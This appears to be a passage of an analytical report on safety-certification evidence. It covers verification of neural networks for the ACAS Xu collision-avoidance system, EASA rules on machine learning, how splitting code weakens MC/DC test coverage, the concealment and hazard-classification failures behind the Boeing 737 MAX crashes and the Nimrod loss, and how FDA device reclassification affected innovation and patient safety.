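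The networks look worse when compared with the tables entry by entry. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, checked five of the most widely used networks. They matched the table in 92% to 99% of cases where it listed no conflict, but in only 57% to 70% of cases where it listed a turn. This may not contradict the simulations, since a strong left turn could avoid a collision just as well as a weak one. But a builder who must show that the software matches its specification can't rely on a different turn being equally safe.

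Christensen and colleagues studied a remedy called a safety net, which pairs a network with a small table of the cases it gets wrong. The system checks this table first and uses the network only for cases not listed there. It therefore gives the right advice at every point in the original table, even if the network is poor, but a poorer network needs a larger table of corrections.

Christensen and colleagues tried this on simplified, open-source versions of ACAS X. For vertical manoeuvres, the networks were right in about 98% of cases, but the corrections for the rest took up 99.4% of the system's 223 megabytes. Much of that size came from the file format, which they chose because it is easy for auditors to inspect. They estimate that a compact format would reduce the total to about 20 megabytes. The full version of ACAS X covers many more situations and would need considerably more memory.

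Boniol and colleagues converted each of the five ACAS Xu tables into a binary decision diagram instead of a neural network. The diagram gives advice by working through a series of yes-or-no questions about the encounter. Similar encounters usually call for the same advice, so many branches are identical and can be merged. The program has about 1.5 million lines of automatically generated code, but they could check it against every entry in the tables. The results below are for the table that applies after a strong right turn, with times measured on a desktop computer.

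| Design | Memory (megabytes) | Same advice as the table? | Average time (microseconds) | Longest time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | 944 | Yes | 123 | 7,964 |
| Neural networks | 0.5 | Not always | 1.6 | 3,010 |
| Networks with safety net | at least 65 | Yes | not measured | not measured |
| Decision diagram | 2.8 | Yes | 0.45 | 2,640 |

The memory figures somewhat overstate the diagram's advantage, because the table also stores a score for each possible piece of advice. For a fair comparison, Boniol and colleagues put the table at about 94 megabytes, still more than 30 times the diagram's size. The diagram was also faster on average than the networks on all four small embedded computers they tried. On a specialised chip, its longest time fell to 2.2 microseconds, close to its average of 1.4, which would make its timing much easier to certify.

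So the verifiable design was faster than the learned one, but less capable. To handle several approaching aircraft at once, ACAS Xu has to combine the scores for each. The diagram doesn't contain the scores, so it can deal with only one aircraft at a time. Adding them would make it much larger, and Boniol and colleagues leave that problem open.

An exact copy can also reproduce mistakes in the original. Other researchers had proposed ten properties that the system should have, such as giving certain advice in certain situations, and had proved them for some of the networks. Boniol and colleagues found that four of the ten fail in at least one of the original tables, so either the tables give bad advice in places or the properties were badly chosen. Matching the specification perfectly doesn't show which. Rushby says faults in specifications have contributed to real incidents.

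Certification only partly explains why the networks have not replaced the tables. The original problem was a lack of memory, and these studies show researchers adapting their designs to expected rules more than regulators rejecting finished products. But the need for an exact match did change what researchers built. It made the smallest design unacceptable by itself, and the first fix made that design over a hundred times larger. Boniol and colleagues published a better alternative eight years after the 2018 simulations. The demand for exactness may have delayed a system that would have worked well enough.

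### What European rules allow

Under European guidance, even a learned system with unusually strong evidence could be excluded. In its March 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA said it would initially accept no machine-learning components containing items at level A or B. It limited unsupervised learning, in which a model finds patterns in unlabelled data, to level D. EASA explained that there were not yet accepted ways to meet some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels, and promised to revisit the limits as experience grew.

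EASA also ruled out lowering the level of an item inside a machine-learning component, so a builder can't describe a network as less critical because a table in the same component corrects its mistakes. Christensen and colleagues argue that a safety net satisfies several of EASA's objectives automatically, but it would apparently still be excluded if its function were at level A or B. This weakens the incentive to guard a network, at least when the guard is in the same component.

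The rules are still developing. EASA lists two recent steps in a September 2026 conference paper. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA told Halldale that these would at first limit how critical AI systems can be. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. In June 2026, EASA published a draft of its next concept paper. According to EASA's announcement, the draft covers more techniques, including reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), and also covers operations where no human is present. The consultation closed in August.

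Industry and regulators are also working on a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft, called ED-324. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first version in mid-2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the European working group's web page, still lists it as a draft, due for publication on 31 December 2026. Bezzecchi and colleagues say the first version will cover only levels C and D, because the group could not agree on guidance for A and B. The FAA is concerned that the draft focuses mostly on how developers build a model and not enough on how the finished model behaves.

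The FAA has meanwhile worked through individual applications. Collins Aerospace applied to use a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, in place of an algorithm that needs much more computing power. Collins chose this function because it was only level D and the pilot would always make the decision. It submitted evidence about the network's training data, training process and performance, and the FAA agreed on how such evidence could satisfy the existing rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, present this as proof that regulators can certify machine learning under existing processes. The case is good evidence that they can do so for an advisory function at level D, where a bad recommendation might waste fuel but the pilot can ignore it.

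## How have aviation projects met the evidence requirement without the safety behind it?

Programmers can make one of aviation's strictest testing rules much easier to satisfy by splitting long logical expressions into short ones. The program behaves the same way, but fewer and weaker tests now satisfy the rule. Researchers have measured how much weaker the tests become on real avionics software, but not how often companies split code for this reason. Official inquiries into fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX and the Royal Air Force's Nimrod provide clearer evidence of gaming, though they also found wishful thinking and ordinary mistakes alongside deception.

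### How can a program pass every test and still be wrong?

DO-178C requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) for the most critical software. MC/DC applies to decisions, which are expressions that join true-or-false conditions with words such as "and" and "or". A set of tests satisfies it if every condition takes both values and the tests show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. In "A and B", changing B makes no difference while A is false, so B's effect can be tested only when A is true. Three tests are enough: both true, only A true, and only B true.

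*The Effect of Program and Model Structure on the Effectiveness of MC/DC* (Gay, Rajan and colleagues, 2016) uses the decision "(in_1 or in_2) and in_3" to show what can go wrong. Suppose this decision controls reverse thrust, which slows an aircraft after landing. In_1 means the left wheels are on the ground, in_2 means the right wheels are, and in_3 means the pilot has pulled a lever. Reverse thrust should work only when both sets of wheels are down, but the programmer mistakenly wrote "or" instead of "and" between in_1 and in_2.

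The programmer could write the decision as a single expression, or split it in two:

expr_1 = in_1 or in_2

out_1 = expr_1 and in_3

Both versions do the same thing and contain the same mistake, but they need different tests.

| Left wheels down | Right wheels down | Lever pulled | In the tests for the split version | In the tests for the single expression | Faulty code allows reverse thrust | Correct code would allow it |
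|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The four tests for the split version satisfy MC/DC because they exercise each line fully. But in every test where only one set of wheels is down, the lever has not been pulled, so reverse thrust stays off whatever the first line calculates. This hides the mistake, and the faulty program passes all four tests.

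For the single expression, a test of the left wheels counts only if their state can change the final outcome, which requires the lever to be pulled. The tests must therefore include a landing on one set of wheels with the lever pulled, and in that test reverse thrust comes on when it shouldn't.

Rajan, Whalen and Heimdahl (2008) calculate in *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on MC/DC Test Adequacy Coverage* that the tests for the split version would score only 33% on the single expression, though they note that no standard way exists to score partial coverage. In Bloomfield and Rushby's terms, a pass is worthless as evidence about this fault, because the program passes whether or not the fault is there.

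### How much weaker do the tests become?

Rajan and colleagues tested six avionics systems that were in production or close to it. They generated tests that fully covered a version of each system with its expressions split into simpler ones, then ran the same tests on a version with most of the expressions combined. Coverage fell by 29.5% on average, and in the worst case from 100% to 13.6%. On two toy examples it fell by less than 1%, so anyone who checked the rule only on small programs could have missed the problem.

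Lower coverage matters only if the tests also miss more faults. Gay and colleagues tested this on four Rockwell Collins systems. Two were parts of the software that manages cockpit displays, and the other two chose the vertical and lateral modes of a flight guidance system. They used a tool to produce split and combined versions of each system. The larger display system had 576 expressions in its split version and 28 in its combined version.

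They then generated tests that reached the highest possible MC/DC on each version. Larger sets of tests tend to find more faults simply because of their size, so the researchers removed redundant tests, in 100 different random ways for each version. They then planted faults one at a time, for example by changing an operator or replacing one variable with another, and discarded any that could never affect the system's output. Each system had between 912 and 8,145 planted faults. The results below are medians for testers who check only the system's outputs.

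| System | Tests for split version | Tests for combined version | Coverage of combined version by split-version tests | Faults that split-version tests found in combined version | Faults that combined-version tests found in combined version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display manager 1 | 27 | 450 | 13% | 0.8% | 68% |
| Display manager 2 | 69 | 250 | 53% | 73% | 89% |
| Vertical guidance | 68 | 334 | 32% | 29% | 86% |
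| Lateral guidance | 28 | 63 | 68% | 49% | 75% |

The combined versions needed between 125% and 1,567% more tests. Tests built for the split versions found between 18% and 99% fewer faults in the combined versions than the combined versions' own tests did. The tests for the first display system became almost useless, while for the second, splitting the code removed 72% of the tests and lost only 18% of the faults found, which a manager might consider a reasonable trade-off.

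A company that splits its code would presumably also ship the split version, so it matters how well the tests find faults in that version. On the first display system, tests built for the split version found only 1.5% of its faults, while tests built for the combined version found 75% of them. Both sets achieve 100% MC/DC on the split code, so a regulator who looks only at coverage can't tell them apart. If a correct program always passes, a pass on the weaker tests scores less than 0.01 on Bloomfield and Rushby's measure, compared with about 0.6 for a pass on the stronger ones.

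There are also more of the stronger tests, but that is only part of the explanation. Gay and colleagues cut the tests for the combined version of this system from 450 to 27, to match the number for the split version. The remaining tests still covered 97% of the combined version, and they found 25% of the faults in the split version. Testing the combined version requires unusual combinations of inputs, which are often the ones that reveal a fault.

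Testers can avoid much of the problem by checking a program's internal values as well as its outputs. In the reverse-thrust example, they would notice that expr_1 was true with only one set of wheels down. When the researchers checked every internal value, the tests for the split versions found 72% to 95% of the faults in those versions, slightly more than the equivalent tests found in the combined versions. But testers would have to work out the correct values of hundreds of variables for every test, and they may not be able to observe them all on an aircraft's computer. Gay and colleagues think this would usually cost too much.

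### Is anyone actually splitting code to pass?

The experiment shows that developers have an economic incentive to split their code and how splitting it would affect the tests, but not how many developers do it. All four systems came from one manufacturer, and the researchers made the split versions themselves.

Programmers also split code for good reasons. Short expressions are easier to read, and splitting lets a program calculate a value once and reuse it. Some teams may weaken their tests without choosing to. When Gay and colleagues wrote, Simulink, a tool for designing control software as diagrams, measured MC/DC separately for each logical operator, which has the same effect as splitting every decision.

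This makes the shortcut hard to punish, because an inspector can't fault code for being neatly split. Gay and colleagues therefore recommend letting developers write the code however they like but measuring MC/DC on a combined version, which a tool can produce automatically. This remedy works whatever the developer's motive. Testing then takes more work, but in the experiment the tests also achieved 99% to 100% coverage of the split versions.

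The experiment may exaggerate the problem for ordinary certified projects. Its tests came from a program that does only the minimum needed to satisfy each coverage goal, whereas engineers working to DO-178C write tests from the requirements and then use coverage to find what they have missed. Gay and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to produce weaker tests than the alternatives. But tools that generate tests directly from coverage goals are becoming more common, and a company under pressure to save money has a reason to use them.

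Gay, Staats and colleagues reported in *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation* that, on four Rockwell Collins systems, tests generated to satisfy the MC/DC coverage rule or two simpler ones found up to 40.6% fewer faults than the same number of random tests. The researchers got better results when they generated random tests first and used coverage only to choose among them. This is a measured example of Goodhart's law, because coverage was more useful as a check on tests produced for another reason than as a target.

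The same study included two parts of an infusion pump. Tests generated for coverage found at least as many planted faults in the pump software as random tests did, though generally fewer than half of them. On a set of real faults from the same two systems, the coverage tests did as much as 93.4% worse than the random ones. The value of a coverage figure therefore depends on the program, the kind of fault, and how the testers reached the figure.

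### The 737 MAX: keeping a new system out of sight

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators for a US House committee blamed faulty design criteria and assumptions. Better tests of the code would probably not have prevented the crashes, because they would have checked whether the code met its requirements, not whether those criteria and assumptions were sound.

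The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) after an 18-month investigation, in which it received an estimated 600,000 pages of records and held about two dozen official interviews. The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, so its judgements about Boeing's motives are those of congressional investigators, not of a court.

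The 737 MAX was the latest version of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines made it aerodynamically unstable in some critical situations, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could automatically push the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle at which the wing meets the air, but a fault in just one could make MCAS push the nose down when it didn't need to.

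Boeing wanted pilots who already flew the 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. The House committee's report describes a design objective of requiring only "Level B" training, which pilots can complete on a computer. The investigators also found that competition from Airbus's new A320neo had led Boeing to cut costs and protect its production schedule, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020).

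MCAS, an unfamiliar system that could move the aircraft's nose by itself, threatened this plan because the FAA might examine it closely and require more training. Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed "culture of concealment" in 737 MAX design, report says* quotes the committee's finding that Boeing played down MCAS as a new system for these reasons. In 2013, Boeing employees described it as an addition to Speed Trim, a system the 737 already had. This is avoidance, because Boeing relabeled the software without changing it. Boeing also left MCAS out of crew manuals and tried to persuade regulators not to require simulator training, as Fox Business reported in *US House report blasts failures of Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX certification*.

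The evidence is stronger on what Boeing disclosed than on how the training goal changed the design. For example, Boeing rejected an indicator light that would have shown pilots that MCAS existed. That decision fits the goal of keeping training short, but Boeing may have had other reasons for it.

### How did the hazard classification reduce the evidence?

Boeing didn't classify MCAS as safety-critical, according to the committee. This mattered because more severe failures call for more evidence, and engineers judge severity partly by how they assume pilots will respond. An unwanted nose-down command is a nuisance if pilots recognise and correct it at once, but it can destroy the aircraft if they are confused for too long. An optimistic assumption about pilots can therefore reduce the evidence required for the same software.

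A more severe classification would probably also have changed the design. Airliner manufacturers normally have to show that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. If Boeing had accepted that an unwanted activation could be catastrophic, it would have struggled to justify a system that one faulty sensor could trigger.

The committee concluded that Boeing's assumptions about pilot response times were wrong. The assumptions also conflicted with the training goal, because Boeing was relying on pilots to react quickly and correctly to a system it hadn't told them about. Boeing should have doubted the assumptions, because one of its test pilots had been involved in a ten-second MCAS test scenario that the committee's report labels "catastrophic".

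Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification complied with the regulations. The committee saw this as an indictment of the regulations, since a compliant aircraft had crashed twice in under five months. Its investigators also found that MCAS, even if it met the regulations, violated Boeing's own design guidelines.

Part of the explanation may be that the FAA didn't judge the evidence alone. It delegates some certification work to the manufacturer's employees. JURIST lists their conflicts of interest, and Boeing's influence over the FAA's oversight, among the five main factors the committee identified. An engineer who represents the regulator but works for the manufacturer has to decide whether to ask for evidence that could delay their employer's most important product.

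The committee's best examples of deception are describing MCAS as part of an older system and omitting it from the manuals, because both withheld information from people who needed it. The assumption about pilots looks more like wishful reasoning. An engineer could have made it in good faith, but the company had a financial interest in it, and the company's own test result was evidence against it.

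Concealment could also follow an honest error. The MAX had an alert to warn crews when the two angle sensors disagreed, but it didn't work on most of the fleet. According to the committee's report, Boeing discovered this fault, which suggests that the company hadn't intended it. Boeing then made a separate decision not to tell the FAA and pilots, which the committee treats as part of a "culture of concealment".

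Boeing accepted that it had made mistakes and said it had since made fundamental changes, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures for deadly 737 Max plane*. In January 2020, it also dropped its opposition to simulator training, which meant giving up the cheaper training that had been a selling point for the aircraft.

### The Nimrod: a finished safety case with unfinished hazards

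On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The fire started in a part of the fuselage that the crew couldn't reach (Haddon-Cave, 2017, *Zen and Safety Cases*). Fuel had probably overflowed during mid-air refuelling, then touched a pipe carrying hot air from the engines.

Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, investigated the wider causes of the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230 for the government in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, which Parallel Project Training reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, traces the danger to design changes made in about 1969, 1979 and 1989. Nobody had recognised the danger by the time the Ministry of Defence began to require safety cases for military aircraft in 2002.

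The requirement came more than 30 years after the first Nimrod entered service, too late to influence the original design. It could only prompt the ministry to look for hazards and fix them. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two phases of the safety case, and the ministry's Nimrod team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The work took almost four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

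BAE Systems handed over its part of the Nimrod safety case in 2004 with 40% of the hazards marked "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including hazard H73, the risk of fire from the hot pipe. For many of the open hazards, the company had only recommended "further work". Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems gave the impression at the handover meetings that the job was complete, and deliberately didn't disclose how much remained.

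The ministry's team could have discovered this by reading the reports carefully, but it didn't. It had put a fairly junior person in charge of the project without proper supervision. It later dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 as "Tolerable", on grounds Haddon-Cave called manifestly inadequate. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

QinetiQ's signature provided no evidence about the aircraft, because QinetiQ would have signed whether BAE Systems had resolved all the hazards or none of them. On paper, though, three organisations had contributed to the case or checked it, which might reassure a regulator much as three separate safety devices might reassure an engineer.

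### Deception, complacency or incompetence?

Haddon-Cave described the production of the safety case as "a story of incompetence, complacency, and cynicism". These words correspond fairly well to honest error, wishful reasoning and deception, and he found examples of each.

BAE Systems' conduct at the handover was the clearest deception, but complacency was more widespread. Many of those involved treated the safety case as paperwork because they assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of successful flying. That record was real evidence, but weaker than it looked. The permanent refuelling equipment that probably spilled the fuel dated only from about 1989, and many years of safe flights provide little evidence about the risk of a fire that needs a rare combination of a spill and a hot pipe. There had also been a warning in November 2004, when a hot-air duct on another Nimrod ruptured.

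The safety case was also full of factual mistakes and wrongly categorised risks, which need not have been deliberate. The designers who created the hazard decades earlier had presumably made an honest error too. The ministry's staff were under heavy pressure because its logistics organisation was trying to cut costs by 20% in five years. Haddon-Cave blamed structure, culture and procedure for the ministry's failings, and rejected a coroner's remark that it had a "cavalier approach to safety".

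Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident. BAE Systems responded that the cause "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. The physical evidence was incomplete, since most of the wreckage disappeared. But Haddon-Cave's conclusion is plausible because the team already had the hot pipe on its list of dangers and needed only to assess it properly.

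A proper safety case for the Nimrod might have cost much more. Consultancy fees for a second one came to more than £3 million, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. The extra cost may reflect waste as well as greater care, since Haddon-Cave criticised the ministry's whole system of safety cases as ineffective and wasteful. He recommended bringing the work in-house, making it more focused and renaming the documents "risk cases".

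The review also led to a new regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, which found some of the same faults in later safety cases. Its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* describes many of them as collections of evidence with no coherent argument from that evidence to the claim that the aircraft is safe. The authority attributes this to well-intentioned people. A regulator that looks only for dishonesty would therefore miss many safety cases that are complete on paper but give little reason to believe the aircraft is safe.

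## What happened to medical devices when less approval evidence was required?

When the FDA moved some high-risk devices into a class that needs less evidence, companies filed far more patents for them and submitted many more versions for clearance. When it stopped reviewing some simpler devices before sale, more companies entered the market, and reports of serious harm fell relative to similar devices. But most of these products were old and well understood. A study of newer heart devices finds that demanding trials can be worth the delay when nobody yet knows how well a product works.

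### What does each class of device have to show?

The FDA sorts devices by risk. Class I covers low-risk products such as tongue depressors, whose makers usually only have to register their facilities. For Class II, a company typically has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called a predicate device. Class III covers devices with high or poorly understood risks, including most that are markedly new. These devices generally need premarket approval, which depends on clinical evidence.

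Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, puts the average cost of meeting FDA requirements at $24 million for a Class II device and $75 million for a Class III device. Class II review also delays a product by ten months on average. These figures come from a 2010 survey in which 204 mostly early-stage companies reported their own costs. Experienced companies may pay less, and companies that want lighter regulation have a reason to report high costs. The exact amounts are therefore less reliable than the finding that Class III devices cost much more than Class II devices to bring through the FDA.

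### How did companies respond?

Rogers studied reclassifications between 1980 and 2015. The FDA moved twelve types of device from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, including daily-wear soft contact lenses, spinal fusion devices and digital mammography machines. A much larger group, including hospital beds and ventilator tubing, moved from Class II to Class I, mostly in 1996 and 1998.

Rogers compared the change in each reclassified type with the change in types that the FDA did not reclassify at the time. For example, extended-wear contact lenses stayed in Class III when daily-wear lenses moved to Class II. A new lens material that caused a burst of patents would probably have affected both. Rogers used three comparison groups: devices with a similar earlier record, devices for similar conditions, and devices that the FDA reclassified later. In the decade before reclassification,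 the affected devices and those with a similar record followed similar trends.

The timing was also hard for companies to predict. The contact lens decision took about ten years, largely because the key evidence was in manufacturers' confidential applications.

The results below use Rogers's preferred comparison group, devices with a similar earlier record. Each figure is a yearly average for one type of device, and an asterisk marks a change statistically significant at the 5% level.

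| Outcome | Class III to II: before | Class III to II: change | Class II to I: before | Class II to I: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents filed | 8.3 | +11.6* | 16.5 | +10.4 |
| Devices submitted to the FDA | 0.95 | +3.0* | no data | no data |
| Companies making their first FDA submission | 0.07 | +0.42* | no data | no data |
| New companies filing patents | 3.9 | +6.4* | 7.5 | +5.4* |
| Reported hospitalisations | 0.25 | +3.0* | 0.14 | −1.8* |
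| Reported deaths | 0.08 | +0.9 | 0.21 | −0.4 |

Moving devices from Class III to Class II raised patent filings by about 140% and device submissions by about 315%. First-time entry rose by 600%, but from a very low base. Each type of device went from attracting roughly one new company every 14 years to one every two years.

Some of the new submissions were probably for devices that companies had already finished or were selling in Europe, since submissions jumped immediately. But patents rose gradually, as they would if companies had started new development work. The later patents also received two to three times as many citations. One contact lens patent, which Rogers values at $930 million, contributed to the ACUVUE brand. When Rogers counted only patents that a language model identified as describing medical devices, the increase was about a third smaller, but still substantial.

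The heavier requirement seems to have held back inexperienced companies most. After the move to Class II, submissions rose by about 850% among the companies with the least experience of FDA review and about 50% among those with the most. The kinds of invention also changed, with large increases in patents on catheter delivery systems and on polymers and coatings. In the earlier payoff calculation's terms, the lower cost of passing made more designs worth building.

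Moving devices from Class II to Class I had smaller and less certain effects. The number of new companies filing patents rose by 72%, but this increase wasn't statistically significant under two of the three alternative methods in Rogers's appendix. Total patent filings didn't rise significantly in the preferred comparison.

Rogers also reports that prices fell by 32% for outpatient procedures that use the deregulated devices. The estimate is a fall of 0.32 on a logarithmic scale, which is about 27%. It covers only 15 of the 56 eligible device types, because a language model had to link each device to a procedure in insurance records. When professional medical coders made the links instead, they covered 48 types and the estimated fall was about 13%. Prices for procedures using the former Class III devices barely changed, but Rogers could link only three types of these devices.

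### Did patients come to more harm?

Rogers concludes that moving devices from Class III to Class II caused no significant increase in serious adverse events, such as deaths and hospitalisations. This is true of the combined measure, but reported hospitalisations alone rose significantly in the preferred comparison and under all three alternative statistical methods. The increases were about the same size with the other two comparison groups, but were not statistically significant under the main method.

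The extra reports might mean only that more patients were using the devices. Rogers couldn't check this because too few devices could be matched to records of how often doctors used them. Rogers's cost-benefit table includes about one extra death a year per device type, with a range from slightly fewer deaths to 2.4 more. With only 12 device types, the study can't rule out a serious loss of safety.

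For devices that moved from Class II to Class I, Rogers estimates 61% to 71% fewer hospitalisations than there would otherwise have been. The table shows that reported hospitalisations averaged 0.14 a year before the move, so they can't have fallen by 1.8. They must instead have risen much less than for the comparison devices.

Fiedler, in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, suggests that the apparent improvement in safety may reflect changes in reporting. The FDA's database of adverse events gradually expanded to include more kinds of report, and it began including manufacturers' reports in 1996, the year of many of the reclassifications. If this added more reports for the comparison devices than for the deregulated ones, deregulation would appear to improve safety. The two groups had similar trends before 1996, but this is weak evidence against the explanation because the database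 contained so few reports then.

Rogers has since tested this explanation. Serious reports from people other than manufacturers also fell, as did serious events per procedure among the devices with usage records. The deregulated devices were eventually recalled at about half the rate of the comparison devices, though the recall data begin only in 2000 and can't show what happened before the change. These checks make it unlikely that the reporting change explains the whole result, but the exact size of the improvement remains doubtful.

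### Can lawsuits replace approval evidence?

Rogers attributes the improvement mainly to legal liability. In the early 1990s, US courts often protected makers of Class II devices from injury claims because the FDA had cleared their products. Makers of Class I devices didn't have this protection, so a company whose device moved to Class I avoided the FDA's review but faced greater liability if the device hurt someone.

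In the earlier payoff calculation, the expected penalty pL applied only to a company that gamed its evidence. Liability extends a similar penalty to companies that did honest but inadequate safety work. Liability also depends on what happens to patients, so a company can't avoid it just by doing well on a test.

The threat of liability works only if the company can pay. A company with $5 million in assets loses at most $5 million, even if its product causes $50 million of harm. Consistent with this, Rogers found that after deregulation the largest companies became over 150% more likely to patent a safety feature, while smaller companies responded less and had smaller reductions in serious events. Rogers suggests requiring small companies to carry liability insurance, so that an insurer has a reason to check their safety work.

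In 2015, the FDA moved more than 200 device types from Class II to Class I, which removed its review of them. Most of their makers were already exposed to lawsuits, so their liability hardly changed. Rogers found no significant change in serious events or recalls. This fits the liability explanation, and it also suggests that the FDA's review of these devices had done little to make them safer.

The timing of the 1996 reclassifications makes it hard to separate the effect of deregulation from the effect of a Supreme Court ruling that year. In slides on an earlier version of the study, Rogers notes that Class II devices generally lost their legal protection after the ruling. Many of the deregulated devices would therefore have faced more lawsuits even if they had stayed in Class II.

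### Does it matter how old the technology is?

Rogers's other explanation is that device types mature. Engineers and regulators learn how a type of device fails and write standards to prevent those failures. After that, more premarket evidence may reveal little.

To test this, Rogers compared the effect of each reclassification with how many years earlier the device had been introduced. Rogers measured safety by the share of adverse event reports that were serious. On average, this share rose after younger devices were reclassified and fell after older ones were. The change went from a rise to a fall at a device age of about 30 years for moves from Class III to Class II, and 63 years for moves from Class II to Class I.

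Relaxing the requirement early could therefore be dangerous. If the fitted line holds for younger devices, moving a ten-year-old device type from Class III to Class II would raise the serious share by about ten percentage points. But patenting also increased most for younger devices, so the devices with the strongest innovation case for relaxing the requirement also carry the greatest risk to patients.

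The 30-year figure comes from only 25 device types, so it is a rough guide at best. Rogers estimates that more than 80% of current Class III types are older than that and presents them as candidates for lighter rules. But age alone may not justify lighter rules, because the FDA chose the devices it reclassified partly for their good safety records, and an old device may still be in Class III because it is dangerous. Fiedler thinks the Class III results are unlikely to generalise, since the reclassified devices differ greatly from those that remain.

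### Are more patents good for patients?

A patent may protect a better device, one that nobody sells, or one that mainly takes customers from a rival. Rogers estimates benefits of about $53 million a year for each reclassified device type, counting 20% of the patents' market value as a gain to society. Fiedler questions the 20% share and how the calculation treats research costs. The estimate also leaves out changes in device quality that don't appear in adverse event reports.

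Small changes in these assumptions greatly change estimates for the whole industry. A Cato Institute brief on a 2023 version of the study suggested that up to $55 billion a year in benefits might be lost under current Class II rules. Rogers's conference slides gave $132 billion, or 77% of the market. Both figures assume that results from devices the FDA selected would apply to those it didn't.

*Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) measures the benefits more directly by studying coronary stents, which doctors implant to treat narrowed heart arteries. Between 2004 and 2013, the European Union required evidence that a stent was safe, while the United States also required evidence that it was effective, which usually meant a large clinical trial.

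European doctors had 39 stents to choose from on average, compared with 11 for American doctors. When both regions approved a stent, European doctors got it ten months earlier. But they had less published evidence about the stents sold only in Europe. Companies had published trials for only 20% of these, compared with 85% of FDA-approved stents. The average published trial had 280 patients for the Europe-only stents and 1,313 for the FDA-approved ones.

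Doctors seem to have valued the extra evidence. While a stent was going through an American trial, European doctors' use of it became steadier and increased on average. Neither happened with stents that weren't in American trials, although doctors had been about equally uncertain about both groups of stents at first.

Grennan and Town then built a model of the market to estimate the best amount of testing. With no testing, only about half as many patients would receive a stent, because doctors and patients would be too unsure of the results. The total benefit to patients and companies was highest when trials lasted 16 or 17 months longer than Europe required. American policy was statistically indistinguishable from this optimum.

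These results are compatible with Rogers's. When Grennan and Town halved the assumed uncertainty about new stents, the best policy involved almost no testing beyond the European requirement. When they doubled it, the best trials were slightly longer than in the main estimate. Extra evidence is most valuable when products vary a lot and buyers can't tell which are good. This is less likely for hospital beds than for new heart implants. The stent study can't show what would happen without safety evidence, though, because both regions required it.

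Grennan and Town also found that doctors learned almost nothing from the ordinary use of stents in Europe, where nobody systematically recorded which stent each patient had and how the patient fared. If doctors could learn as much from such records as from a trial, at no extra cost, regulators could drop the extra premarket testing and raise the total benefit by 15% to 18%. This is an upper limit, because setting up the record-keeping would cost money.

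Europe has since tightened its device rules. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* (Azamatov, Sadenova and Boldyryev, 2026) cites surveys in which manufacturers report moving first approvals and launches out of the EU in response. Manufacturers have an interest in emphasising such effects, but the European Commission's own evaluation also found that the rules had unintentionally harmed patient care. The Commission proposed simplifying the rules in December 2025.

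### Does the requirement affect which inventions companies attempt?

Grennan and Town take the supply of new stents as given, so they don't measure inventions that companies abandon because the trials would take too long. The best evidence on this concerns cancer drugs, not devices. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) found that private research favours treatments for late-stage cancer, where trials are shorter, over early treatment and prevention. It also found, according to the think tank IFP, that blood cancers attracted 112% more private research than solid tumours. The FDA more often approves blood cancer drugs on early signs of benefit, without waiting to see how long patients live. *What inventions are we missing?* (Williams, 2019) puts the loss from longer trials at 890,000 years of life among Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003. As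 The Journalist's Resource points out, the 2015 study couldn't separate companies' impatience from the effect of patents, which can run down during a long trial.

The first company to make a new type of device also faces a longer wait. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that pioneers spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in approval than the companies that followed them. The delay added at least 7% to the cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. The working paper version covered 847 approvals in 249 product categories, according to OrthoStreams' *What's the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015). Companies short of money were 25% to 52% less common among pioneers than among followers, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*. The delay may therefore discourage small companies from going first.

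Stern found that the first devices of their kind took longer to approve mainly because it was unclear what evidence the FDA wanted and how to assess it. The novelty of the technology had little to do with the delay, and approval was faster once the agency had published clear guidelines. Regulators could therefore reduce the penalty for going first by settling the evidence requirement earlier, without lowering it.

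## Does approval by comparison with older devices favour small changes and narrow AI?

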